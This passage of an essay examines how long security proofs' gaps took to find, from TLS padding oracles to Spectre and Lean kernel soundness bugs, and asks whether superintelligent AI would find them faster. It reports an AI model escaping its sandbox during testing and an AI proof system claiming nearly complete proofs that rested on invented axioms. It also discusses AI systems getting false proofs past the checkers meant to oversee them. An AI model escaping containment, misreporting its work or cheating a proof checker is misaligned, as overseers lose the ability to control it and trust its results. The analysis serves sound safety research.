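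In 2002, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed how an attacker could use that one bit of information to decrypt a block y. The attacker makes up a block r and sends r followed by y. The receiver computes F⁻¹(y) ⊕ r and reacts differently depending on whether the result ends in valid padding. The attacker keeps changing the last byte of r until the receiver accepts. The result then most likely ends in 1, in which case the last byte of F⁻¹(y) is the last byte of r XORed with 1. Each byte takes about 128 attempts on average, so an eight-byte block takes about 1,024.

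TLS gave some protection by ending the session at the first padding error. An attacker therefore had only a 1 in 256 chance of recovering the last byte of a block before having to start again on a new connection.

This gap took about a year to find and longer to close. TLS software could send the same error for bad padding and for a bad MAC, but if it skipped the MAC check after finding bad padding, it still replied sooner than it did for a bad MAC. In February 2003, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, began computing the MAC in both cases to get "(nearly) uniform timing".

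In 2013 an attack called Lucky Thirteen exploited the small remaining timing difference. The time needed to compute a MAC depends slightly on the length of the message, which in turn depends on how much padding the receiver removes. The TLS 1.1 standard had described this leak in 2006 as too small to exploit. People had therefore known about the gap for at least seven years but lacked a way to use it. Developers fixed it by rewriting the code so that its running time no longer depended on the padding, and TLS 1.3 later dropped the construction.

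### WPA2 and Kocher's timing attacks

WPA2 protects Wi-Fi networks. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved the security of its four-message handshake, in which a device and an access point agree on a fresh key. As described above, such proofs did not model when the device should install that key.

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point. The device installs the encryption key after the third message and then sends the fourth. If the fourth is lost, the access point sends the third again. In 2017, twelve years after this exchange was proven secure, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could block the fourth message. Many devices responded to the repeated third message by reinstalling the same key and resetting their packet counter. They then encrypted new packets with the same secret bits as earlier ones,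 so anyone who knew the contents of an earlier packet could work out a later one. A software update fixed this by stopping devices from reinstalling a key they already use.

Paul Kocher's timing attacks of 1996 reached further, but it is least clear when to start counting the time people took to find them. Systems such as RSA decrypt by raising a number to a secret power, and simple software performs an extra multiplication for every 1 in the binary form of that power. Each multiplication takes slightly more or less time depending on the numbers involved. Kocher showed that someone who times many decryptions can work out the secret bit by bit, because a correct guess at a bit predicts the variation better than a wrong one.

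In the usual adversary models, the attacker saw the outputs of a calculation but not how long it took, so the gap Kocher found was common to a whole family of proofs rather than specific to one theorem. It took 17 years to find if we count from Rabin's 1979 proof, but other starting points are just as reasonable. Kocher suggested a repair called blinding, which multiplies the input by a random number before the secret calculation and removes its effect afterwards, so that the attacker can't predict the numbers inside the calculation.

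| Case | Proof | Attack | Years | What the model left out or got wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH, CBC version | 2002 | 2009 | 7 | The encrypted length field and data arriving in pieces | Counter mode |
| SSH, newer modes | 2016 | 2023 | 7 | Packet counts that don't start at 0 | Reset the counts |
| TLS padding errors | 2001 | 2002 | 1 | Whether the padding was valid | Same error, always compute the MAC |
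| TLS, Lucky Thirteen | 2001 | 2013 | 12 | Small differences in timing | Constant-time code |
| WPA2 handshake | 2005 | 2017 | 12 | When the device installs the key | Refuse to reinstall a key |
| RSA and similar systems | no single proof | 1996 | unclear | The duration of secret calculations | Blinding |

### A faulty proof and an overlooked attacker

Some long delays involve an error in the proof itself rather than a gap between model and reality. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a method for encrypting and authenticating a message in a single pass, along with a proof that it was secure. It became an international standard in 2009. In October 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to forge a message after seeing one encryption, and within weeks other cryptographers had extended the attack to reading messages.

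These attackers used only abilities that the adversary model allowed. The proof relied on an earlier result about OCB2's building blocks that held only if the attacker never used those blocks in a certain combination, but OCB2's handling of the last block allowed that combination. The error went unnoticed for 14 years in the published proof of a standardised system. A proof-checking program would not have accepted the proof until someone showed that the condition held. The standards body withdrew OCB2, but the earlier and later versions, OCB1 and OCB3, were unaffected.

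In the other contrasting case, a formal model helped expose a flaw. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people confirm each other's identity. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob returns her number with one of his own, encrypted for Alice, and she proves who she is by sending his number back.

Gavin Lowe published an attack 17 years later, in 1995. The attacker, Mallory, is a legitimate user of the system. Alice starts a conversation with Mallory, who re-encrypts her first message and passes it to Bob. Bob sends a reply that only Alice can read, and Mallory forwards it to her. Alice believes the reply came from Mallory, so she decrypts Bob's number and sends it to Mallory, who can now finish the exchange with Bob in Alice's name.

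Needham and Schroeder had considered attacks by outsiders on the network but not by a dishonest partner. In 1996 Lowe analyzed the protocol with a model checker, a program that searches every possible run of a small system, and allowed the intruder to take part as an ordinary user. The program found the attack. Lowe repaired the protocol by having Bob include his name in his reply. The model checker found no attack on the repaired version, and Lowe proved that this result for a small system extends to systems of any size.

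### Deliberate searches of verified software

In the cases so far, somebody happened to look and found a gap. Researchers have also chosen verified programs in advance, searched them systematically and reported the results, including the parts where they found no gaps.

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program requires. According to Donaldson (2026), about 6,000 of its 42,000 lines are the compiler itself and 32,000 are the proof. Csmith generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and checks whether the results differ. In 2011 its creators, Xuejun Yang and colleagues, reported more than 325 bugs across the compilers they tested.

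They did find a few in CompCert. Some were in the front end, which reads the C program and which the proof did not yet cover. Another came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on how large a number can fit in one instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that doesn't exist. This was a small, harmless model-reality gap, because the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction.

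Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code errors in the verified part of CompCert after about six years of processor time. Csmith's random programs are a poor substitute for an attacker, since they don't target the proof's assumptions. But Csmith found wrong-code errors in every other compiler they tested, so finding none here is good evidence that the proof had removed a whole class of bugs. CompCert's developers responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

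In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of the assumptions behind the proofs of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems (programs that keep data consistent across several computers). Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system, for example to send messages or save data to disk. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols, which programmers of distributed systems usually find the hardest part to get right.

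The bugs were also concentrated in a small part of the trusted computing base. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit that focused on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. So much of this search needed no unusual insight once somebody knew where to look.

Verification tools can fail as well. Donaldson recounts that Csmith exposed 50 bugs in Frama-C, a program for analysing C code. He and his colleagues also tested commercial tools that check whether a chip design matches its description in code. Several could be made to "prove" that two designs were equivalent when they were not.

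### What the record can show

The five dated delays in the table average 7.8 years, but that average is a poor guide to how long a typical gap lasts, because the table contains only gaps that somebody has found. A gap that will take 50 years to find can't yet appear in it. Suppose every gap has the same constant chance of discovery each year, and the average time to discovery is 20 years. Twenty years after the proofs, people would have found about 63 per cent of the gaps. The average delay for those gaps would be about 8.4 years, less than half the true average.

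Another bias works in the opposite direction, because lists of famous failures favour proofs that people had trusted for years. Few people retell the story of a flaw that a colleague pointed out within weeks. Rivest's objection to Rabin's system came quickly, and Anna Lyons found the hole in seL4's model within a month of the warning.

The cases aren't independent either. Two of the five concern SSH and two concern TLS, and one cryptographer, Kenneth Paterson, co-wrote the 2009 attack on SSH, the 2010 and 2016 proofs, and the Lucky Thirteen attack. Nobody knows how many other proven systems belong in the comparison. Some have withstood serious attempts to break them and others have never faced one, but outsiders can't tell which are which.

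The length of the delay depends on the start date chosen. For the 2023 attack on SSH, the table uses 2016, when researchers proved the vulnerable modes secure, which gives a delay of seven years. The delay is about ten years if counted from 2012 and 2013, when developers added those modes, and 21 years if counted from 2002, when the false assumption first appeared in a proof. The essential idea behind the attack was also public by 2015, when Cédric Fournet described a similar attack on a draft of TLS 1.3. The TLS designers changed their draft, but eight more years passed before anyone published the attack on SSH.

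The end of a delay can be just as hard to date. When the 2009 attack first became known, OpenSSH complained that it had received no technical details, but thought the problem was "substantially similar to a known weakness" in SSH. If so, people had known about the problem for years. Albrecht and colleagues answered that the older attacks could only show which of two chosen messages someone had sent, while theirs recovered unknown text. Their case is stronger because the proven CBC version blocked the older attacks but not theirs.

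A delay measured in calendar years also includes the time before anyone looked for bugs. The three systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined had appeared in 2015 and 2016, so their deliberate search found the bugs within about two years. If nobody had examined those systems until 2027, the recorded delays would have been more than ten years, even though the bugs would have been no harder to find.

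## Was it lack of intelligence that made people slow?

The third step of the argument is that people found gaps slowly because of human limits that a superintelligence would not share. A long delay is weak evidence for this. A flaw can go unnoticed for twelve years because it is very hard to think of, or because nobody spent a week looking for it.

### Five causes of delay

One reason people were slow is that often few of them were looking for these gaps. Kenneth Paterson's name appears in both the SSH and TLS cases, which suggests that the field is small. An AI that could run as thousands of copies would remove this cause. But the number of searchers matters more here than their intelligence, so thousands of copies of a merely competent AI, or a large enough budget for human researchers, might do almost as well.

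Specialists in neighbouring fields also failed to talk to each other. For eight years before the 2023 attack on SSH, the idea behind it had been public knowledge among people working on TLS. A single mind that had read the literature of both fields could have made the connection, which required wide reading more than deep insight.

Some researchers lacked the hardware or instruments they needed. The Rowhammer team had to build a rig before it could test memory modules properly. Intelligence can help someone choose what to measure, but they still need a module to test.

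Computing power can also limit a search. Testing the verified part of CompCert with Csmith used about six years of processor time. A cleverer program might search as thoroughly in fewer trials. But some searches have no known shortcut. For example, trying every key of a good cipher takes the same number of trials whoever does it.

Intelligence helps most directly when people lack an idea. Before Kocher published his timing attacks in 1996, a cryptographer could understand RSA fully and never think to time its computations.

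### Spectre and Meltdown

Several of these causes were at work in Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that became public on 3 January 2018.

A processor may wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory, so in the meantime it runs later instructions early (out-of-order execution). When it reaches a choice that depends on the missing value, it predicts the outcome and continues (speculative execution). If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. As Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Spectre Attacks*, people had assumed that this discarded work did not affect security.

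But the processor's cache still holds whatever data the discarded instructions fetched. Suppose a program checks that a number x is within the bounds of a list, reads item x, and uses that item to decide which part of a second list to read. In one version of Spectre, the attacker first supplies many valid values of x, so that the processor predicts the check will pass. The attacker then makes sure the first list's length isn't in the cache and supplies an x that points to a secret byte beyond the end of that list. While the processor waits for the length, it reads the secret byte and fetches the corresponding part of the second list. It then cancels the work, but the fetched part stays in the cache. The attacker times a read from each part, and the fastest read reveals the byte.

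The program itself contains no error. A proof that it never reads past the end of its list would be correct about every instruction the processor officially completes.

*Meltdown* (2018) describes how an ordinary program can read the memory of the operating system's kernel. The program tries to read a kernel address without permission. On a vulnerable chip, the next few instructions run with the forbidden value before the processor stops the program, and they can leave a trace of that value in the cache. On Linux and OS X, the kernel's part of memory gave access to all of physical memory, so the attacker could read all of it.

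Robert Tomasulo of IBM published a method for out-of-order execution in 1967, and Intel brought the technique to personal computers with the Pentium Pro in 1995. The flaws became public about 22 years after that.

People had issued warnings in the meantime. Hackaday (2018), an electronics site, mentions a paper from the early 1990s about the danger of fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries. In a 2016 talk, *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR*, Fogh and Gruss (2016) told a security conference that processor design was relevant to security. (KASLR is a defence that hides where the kernel sits in memory.)

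The timing method was old too. *Timing Leaks Everything* points out that both the Spectre and the Meltdown papers credit Kocher's 1996 work. Kocher, the lead author of the Spectre paper, was as well placed as anyone to think of Spectre, but he took 21 years to publish it. Several groups took the remaining step at almost the same time, which suggests that it wasn't extremely hard.

Flashpoint, a security company, lists three separate reports of Meltdown: one from Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, one from Werner Haas and Thomas Prescher of the firm Cyberus, and one from four researchers at Graz University of Technology. Horn and a group that included Kocher found Spectre independently of each other. According to the Taipei Times (2018), Horn was 22 when he discovered both flaws in April 2017, and he told the chip makers on 1 June.

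These repeated discoveries of Meltdown are unlikely to have been a coincidence. If people discovered it at a constant rate of about once every 22 years, the chance of two or more further discoveries in the roughly nine months between Horn's discovery and publication would have been less than 1 in 1,000. People were no cleverer in 2017 than in 1995, so something else must have raised the rate.

But the Graz discovery wasn't wholly independent. The group had designed a defence called KAISER, which removes most of the kernel from each program's view of memory. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) says it was originally meant to protect KASLR. Gruss (2017) offered it to Linux developers that May in a message titled *[RFC, PATCH] x86_64*, and it later turned out to block Meltdown as well. According to the Taipei Times, the group wondered why others were working so hard to get the defence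 into Linux, and concluded that a much bigger attack must exist. If we leave Graz out, the chance of at least one further discovery rises to only about 3 per cent.

Anders Fogh, a security consultant who came close to finding Meltdown himself, has a good explanation of the timing. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, Fogh (2018) compares research on processors to mapping an unknown country. Researchers began studying cache leaks in earnest around 2005. In 2013 a team noticed that a processor does much of the work of reading kernel memory before it blocks an ordinary program. In 2016 another team showed that branch prediction, the mechanism behind speculation, leaks information. By the end of that year, published results surrounded Meltdown, and researchers reached it at about the same time because they had all started from those results.

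Fogh's story suggests how little attention that spot received. He did most of his research in his spare time, because "CPU bugs don't pay the bills". In March 2017 he pitched the idea in Graz to Daniel Gruss and Michael Schwarz. All three were busy and doubted it would succeed, so they put it off. Fogh returned to it in July, partly because an injury to his climbing partner had left him with free evenings. A more capable mind might have judged the idea's prospects better, which would have been a real advantage, but an employer willing to pay Fogh to work on it full-time might also have saved months.

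Researchers found more flaws once the subject was fashionable. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had predicted this on his blog, Schneier on Security (2018), two days after the announcement, in *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*. In *Fallout*, Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues (2019) showed how to exploit the store buffer, a part of the processor that they describe as previously unexplored, to read data the kernel had recently written. Five of the ten authors had also co-written the Spectre paper, and a sixth, Frank Piessens, had helped to find the flaw in WPA2. A few dozen people like these may account for much of the world's progress on such gaps.

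### Can thought alone find a physical gap?

Fogh also left a record of how far reasoning could take him. In *Negative Result*, Fogh (2017) used Intel's manuals and Tomasulo's method to argue that an ordinary program might be able to read kernel memory. The attack needed four things to be true:

- The processor continues to execute instructions after it has flagged the forbidden read.
- Those instructions finish before the processor stops the program.
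- They can load data into the cache.
- They receive the forbidden value.

Fogh couldn't tell from the manuals whether Intel had built its chips this way, so he tested one in July 2017. The first three conditions held, but the fourth seemed to fail because the chip appeared to supply a zero in place of the secret. He published a negative result, though he warned that speculation past a security violation was "truly bad news". Meltdown turned out to exploit features of most Intel processors, according to Communications of the ACM. Fogh later blamed his failure on oversimplifying the test.

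He had reasoned his way to the right question, but he needed a measurement to answer it, and the measurement misled him. A superintelligence might have designed a better test, but it would still have needed a chip or the chip's blueprints. With the blueprints, it might not have needed a test, because Meltdown follows from the logic of the circuit. Intel's engineers could in principle have deduced it without one.

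A patient, careful reader could have found the gaps in SSH on paper, because they lay between a proof and a public standard or public source code. Finding Rowhammer required much more testing of real hardware. One could predict from physics that tightly packed memory cells might disturb each other, but the number of activations that will flip a given cell depends on small manufacturing variations. Some modules in the original tests showed no errors, and nobody could have identified them by reasoning about memory in general.

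An attacker can often measure a different copy of the device. For example, they can buy a processor to find out whether that model leaks. But to learn which memory cells are weak in the victim's machine, they have to test that machine, as Seaborn and Dullien's program did.

### Search without understanding

Measurement sometimes succeeds with almost no thought behind it. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit could use 100 cells on a reconfigurable chip but had no clock, the regular signal that normally keeps a circuit's parts in step. The algorithm began with random designs. It loaded each one onto the real chip, measured how well it separated the tones, then varied and combined the best designs to produce the next generation.

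After about 5,000 generations of 50 designs each, Thompson had a circuit that worked, but he couldn't fully explain how. A few cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Designers usually treat such cells as perfect switches, which leaves these influences out. The circuit also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, and it worked reliably only over a range of about 10°C.

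In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an even odder result from an algorithm meant to connect transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. One design produced a suitable signal by picking up radio waves from a nearby computer and amplifying them, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial. Arbital's example of an evolved radio comes from this result.

Neither experiment was an attack, and physicists already understood electromagnetic coupling and radio. But the designers' models omitted these effects, and a procedure with no built-in knowledge of electronics exploited them because it tested every candidate on real hardware. It could not have done so in an ordinary circuit simulator, which would have included neither stray coupling nor a nearby computer. An attacker of modest ability who can experiment on the physical device may therefore discover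 things that a much cleverer attacker, working from the documentation, would miss.

But blind search needs a score that improves gradually. Thompson could measure whether one poor circuit separated the tones slightly better than another, but many attacks on a proven system show no sign of progress until they succeed. Understanding matters more in those cases, because the attacker has to know which apparently useless steps will contribute to a working attack.

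### How often do two people find the same flaw?

If inattention causes much of the delay in finding flaws, many findable flaws may still be undiscovered. One way to estimate how many is to measure how often two people independently find the same flaw. The best data on this concern vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. Of these, 12.7 per cent had been reported by more than one party. The share was 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android.

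Ablon and Bogart (2017), of the RAND Corporation, reported a much lower rate in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They obtained data on more than 200 vulnerabilities for which a private group had written working attacks. For a typical stock of secret vulnerabilities, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 per cent within a year and 0.87 per cent within 90 days. When they treated all 14 years of data as a single interval, the figure was 40 per cent. The attacks had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

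The two teams asked different questions. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to its vendor. These people often use similar automated tools on the same popular programs. Ablon and Bogart compared a skilled private group with the public. That group may have looked for different kinds of flaws and found more of them by hand, while others relied on automated testing. The RAND sample was also small, with complete dates for only about 127 vulnerabilities.

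Herr and colleagues probably undercount rediscoveries, because few people report a flaw once a patch is out. This also makes rediscoveries look closer together in time than they are. Even so, the timing is sometimes striking. The Heartbleed flaw sat in OpenSSL for years before two teams found it within days of each other, and something similar happened with Meltdown.

To get from these rates to the number of unseen flaws, we can borrow a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. If one group finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *c* flaws appear on both lists, the total is roughly

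N = ab / c.

So c/a, the share of the first group's flaws that the second group also finds, equals b/N, the share of all the flaws that the second group finds. On the RAND figures, the public would have found only about 6 per cent of the available flaws in a year.

This calculation assumes all flaws are equally easy to find and that the groups search independently. In practice, both groups tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of what remains too low. If they search in different places, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Nobody knows which error is larger. Ablon and Bogart say only that a small overlap may mean that vulnerabilities are dense, very hard to find, or both.

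If flaws are common, an attacker of ordinary ability could find new ones by working longer, and superintelligence would mainly add speed. If flaws are rare and hard to find, a more capable mind might find some that the whole existing profession would miss. Some evidence suggests that the number of remaining flaws can fall. In a Cambridge dissertation, Ozment found signs that people were detecting vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, at a falling rate, though the rate could also fall because people lose interest.

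None of these programs had a security proof. Flaws could be much rarer in a verified system than in these programs, and a larger share of them could be in the hardware.

### A delay in three parts

An invented example puts the causes together. Suppose people take 12 years to find a gap in a proven device. Nobody looks for the first 10 years. A researcher then spends 1.5 years working out where a gap might be, and half a year measuring real devices to confirm it. A superintelligence makes the first two parts a thousand times shorter but needs as long as the researcher for the third. Its total is

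(10 + 1.5) / 1,000 + 0.5 = 0.5115 years.

Inattention now accounts for less than four days and reasoning for about 13 hours. Measurement takes up almost all of the six months that remain. An attacker that thinks a thousand times faster finds this gap only about 23 times sooner, and one that thinks infinitely fast would find it only 24 times sooner.

How much faster a superintelligence would find the gap depends almost entirely on how much measurement the gap requires. If people spent the 12 years only overlooking the gap and reasoning about it, as they might with a public protocol, the superintelligence would need about four days. If five of the 12 years went to measurement, perhaps because the gap appeared only as components aged, the superintelligence would still need about five years.

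A capable attacker could also shorten the measurements by testing many devices at once or working out which test would be most informative. Testing a whole memory chip for Rowhammer errors is slow, but someone who already suspected the effect could flip a bit in a vulnerable row in less than a tenth of a second. But thinking can't speed up physical processes such as the ageing of a component.

Defenders can therefore gain time against physical gaps by keeping the attacker away from the device and others like it. This doesn't help against gaps the attacker can find from documents alone. It is also hard to do when the attacker is a program running on the device, because the program can make some of the measurements from inside.

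## Do today's AI systems find gaps that people missed?

If gaps survive mainly because few people look for them, AI systems well short of superintelligence should already be finding some, since anyone with the money can run hundreds of copies overnight. In 2026 researchers ran such systems on a wide range of software and chip designs. Very few of these came with a proof, so this section begins with a program that did.

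### A verified compression program

lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also express and check mathematical proofs, and proved much of it correct. One of the main theorems states that for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend's attempt to break the program. The author gave the code to an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, which run a program on vast numbers of machine-generated inputs and watch for crashes. In about 19 hours they completed 105,823,818 runs.

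They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the Lean runtime, C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes of memory, but it calculates this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If *n* is close to that limit, the runtime reserves only about 23 bytes, and the program then reads far more data into that space. Every version of Lean 4 had this bug. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base because lean-zip's proofs assume that it works correctly.

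The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. This code used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny archive whose stated size was exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part. For a user who needs to open strangers' files safely, this gap in the proofs is a specification error, since the theorem above covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself.

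The errors were therefore outside the verified part, as they had been in the tests of the CompCert compiler. But the proofs are not the only reason that testing found no errors in the verified part. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, proven or not, and the Claude agent credited the language's type system in its own assessment. The fuzzers looked only for crashes and memory errors, so they could not have detected a side channel such as timing.

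A search of the ordinary zlib went differently. In *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, the security company Trail of Bits describes asking an OpenAI model to look for one dangerous class of bug. People had already reviewed zlib's source code so thoroughly that the model chose to build fuzzing tests for about a dozen entry points instead of reviewing it again. It found several bugs. Trail of Bits estimates that a skilled researcher would have needed weeks to build the same tests. The two searches used different models and methods, and the ordinary zlib is written in C, where memory errors are easy to make, so comparing the searches can't show how much a proof helps.

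### False proofs that passed the checker

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan lets an untrusted AI write its own safety proofs, so an attacker who could get a false proof past the checker would need no other gap. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI found several ways to get false proofs accepted in Lean.

The best-known example is a bug described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from September. The company's engineers found it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. They don't say how much the model contributed, so it is fairest to say that people and an AI found the bug together.

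The bug was in a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. If someone asked for one byte at a position too large for any real string, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean lets users prove a statement either from the definitions or by running compiled code and trusting the answer. Together, one proof of each kind showed that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be proved from a contradiction.

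This was another fault in the trusted computing base. Trail of Bits says it did not affect Lean's kernel, the program that checks each step of a proof. Anyone who used Lean to list the axioms behind the "proof" would have seen an extra one, which shows that it relies on compiled code. The Lean team fixed the memory-safety part within about three hours and the rest within five days.

Two bugs revealed in July were in the kernel itself. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator, a tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

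Comparator gave no protection against the second bug. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. He produced it with AI assistance, according to the developers' account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report. The kernel had failed to check part of certain nested definitions, so it could mistake a value of one type for one of another. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) records that the false proof depended on no axioms, so the check that exposes the Fermat trick would not have caught it.

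Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that an independent checker called Nanoda also accepted the disproof. Nanoda had a different bug from Lean's, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Kumar's proof could exploit both at once. Adding another checker makes a false proof much less likely to pass if checkers fail only by accident, but it is much less of an obstacle to an attacker who can study all of them.

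These kernel bugs are faults in the trusted computing base that let proof errors through. They hardly weaken the case for trusting an honest mathematician's proof, because the author is very unlikely to stumble on one. A system trying to get a false proof accepted, or trained to produce proofs that pass, may search until it finds one. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a bettor named Max argues that AI systems trained on theorem proving will learn to cheat this way. He thinks it may already have happened, because it is unclear whether OpenAI set out to find all the soundness bugs it reported to Lean's developers.

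*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a milder example. An early version of a proof-writing system reported that it had finished 97.1 per cent of the proofs for one library, but an audit found that 11 of them rested on axioms the system had invented.

### Chips that other systems trust

A root of trust is a chip, or part of one, that checks a computer's software when the computer starts up and guards its secret keys. Any proof about the software above it depends on the assumption that the root of trust works correctly. Manufacturers can't repair a flaw in its circuits or permanent start-up code after making the chip.

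In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) built a team of AI agents to look for such flaws. Each searching agent gets one source file and a short description of what the project must protect and from whom. A sceptical agent then rejects weak findings, and another tries to reproduce the rest in the project's own test software. The agents searched six pieces of code from three open-source projects, and the maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown. Five were in the circuit design of OpenTitan, which ships in Chromebooks.

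There are probably fewer than 64 separate bugs, because the count includes duplicates and 37 of the findings came from repeated scans of the same firmware. The label "confirmed" is also less firm than it sounds, since maintainers agreed on only about half of the 56 firmware findings that more than one of them judged. They disagreed largely because one of them gave less weight to a missing safeguard that an attacker could not exploit by itself.

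The agents also missed many bugs. MacDonald and colleagues tested them on 34 known bugs that developers had fixed after the models' training data ended. The agents reported 10 using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 using the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Neither version reported any of the seven bugs that concerned hardening, such as wiping secrets from memory. The Flash agents had at first noticed 18 bugs, but the reviewing agent dismissed eight, including three hardening flaws. Most of the other bugs that both versions missed required knowledge from outside the code, such as a rule in a published standard or a hardware setting that must survive a reset.

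Repeated scans also gave different results. Five scans of one piece of firmware produced 25 distinct issues, and 16 of those appeared in only one scan. The fish-counting method has a version for several catches:

N ≈ S + f₁² / 2f₂,

where S is the number of different fish caught, f₁ the number caught once and f₂ the number caught twice. Here S is 25, f₁ is 16 and f₂ is 5, which gives about 51. So the same agents might have found roughly as many issues again if they had kept going. The estimate is rough, since MacDonald and colleagues matched issues only by their approximate place in the code, but it suggests that running more copies of a merely competent system would help.

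None of this could have uncovered something like Rowhammer, because MacDonald and colleagues assume that hardware outside the part under examination meets its specification, and their agents carry out no physical attacks. The bugs the agents found broke rules that people had written for the project, not theorems. Such a bug would be a fault in the trusted computing base of any proof about software that relies on one of these chips. For example, an early prototype found a bug in Caliptra, a root of trust for data centres, that could let an unprivileged caller read or write memory directly, and seL4's proof assumes that no device misuses that kind of access.

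### Old bugs in ordinary software

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash the machine over the network. These were the most famous finds of 2026, but they did not involve proofs.

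When some data sent over the internet goes missing, the receiver can list the ranges that arrived, so that the sender repeats only the rest. OpenBSD keeps a list of the missing ranges. Its code would crash if a newly reported range started both before a missing range and after everything the receiver had reported so far. No whole number can meet both conditions, but OpenBSD compared 32-bit numbers by subtracting one from the other, which can give a result with the wrong sign when they are about 2³¹ apart. It also didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could supply a number that passed both tests.

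The programmers had used an abstraction, treating the machine's numbers as ordinary whole numbers. The same abstraction led to the Lean runtime bug and to a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a video library. In FFmpeg, a table had room for 16-bit numbers, but the counter that filled it used 32 bits. Programmers have known for decades that machine arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic, but they lacked somebody to check every line for the resulting errors. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues say the models can search even files that people skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before". This supports the view that inattention explains many of the long delays in finding bugs.

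Outsiders had little chance to test these claims at the time, because fewer than 1 per cent of the vulnerabilities had been patched and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. However, contractors who reviewed 198 reports gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the announcement as a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" and notes that only about 50 organisations had access to the model. Anthropic also restricted access because the model had escaped its sandbox during testing, according to daily.dev's *Claude Mythos can exploit decades-old vulnerabilities*. AI agents left their test environments in several other incidents in 2026. By May, Schneier on Security (2026) had run a headline saying that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good at finding bugs.

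Even if every claim is true, a bug in unproven code is weaker evidence about gaps in proofs. Nobody had proved that OpenBSD's network code never writes to an invalid address. Anyone who had tried, using a correct model of machine arithmetic, would have got stuck on the bug and so found it. The discovery shows that an AI can find the kind of error that proofs remove, but not whether it can find the gaps that remain after a proof.

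One of the Mythos Preview results comes closer. The model found a bug in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart when they share a computer. The monitor's programming language guarantees memory safety, except where the programmer switches the guarantee off to deal directly with hardware. As with lean-zip, the bug was in code that the guarantee did not cover. The model could not turn it into a working attack.

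### No new physical effect so far

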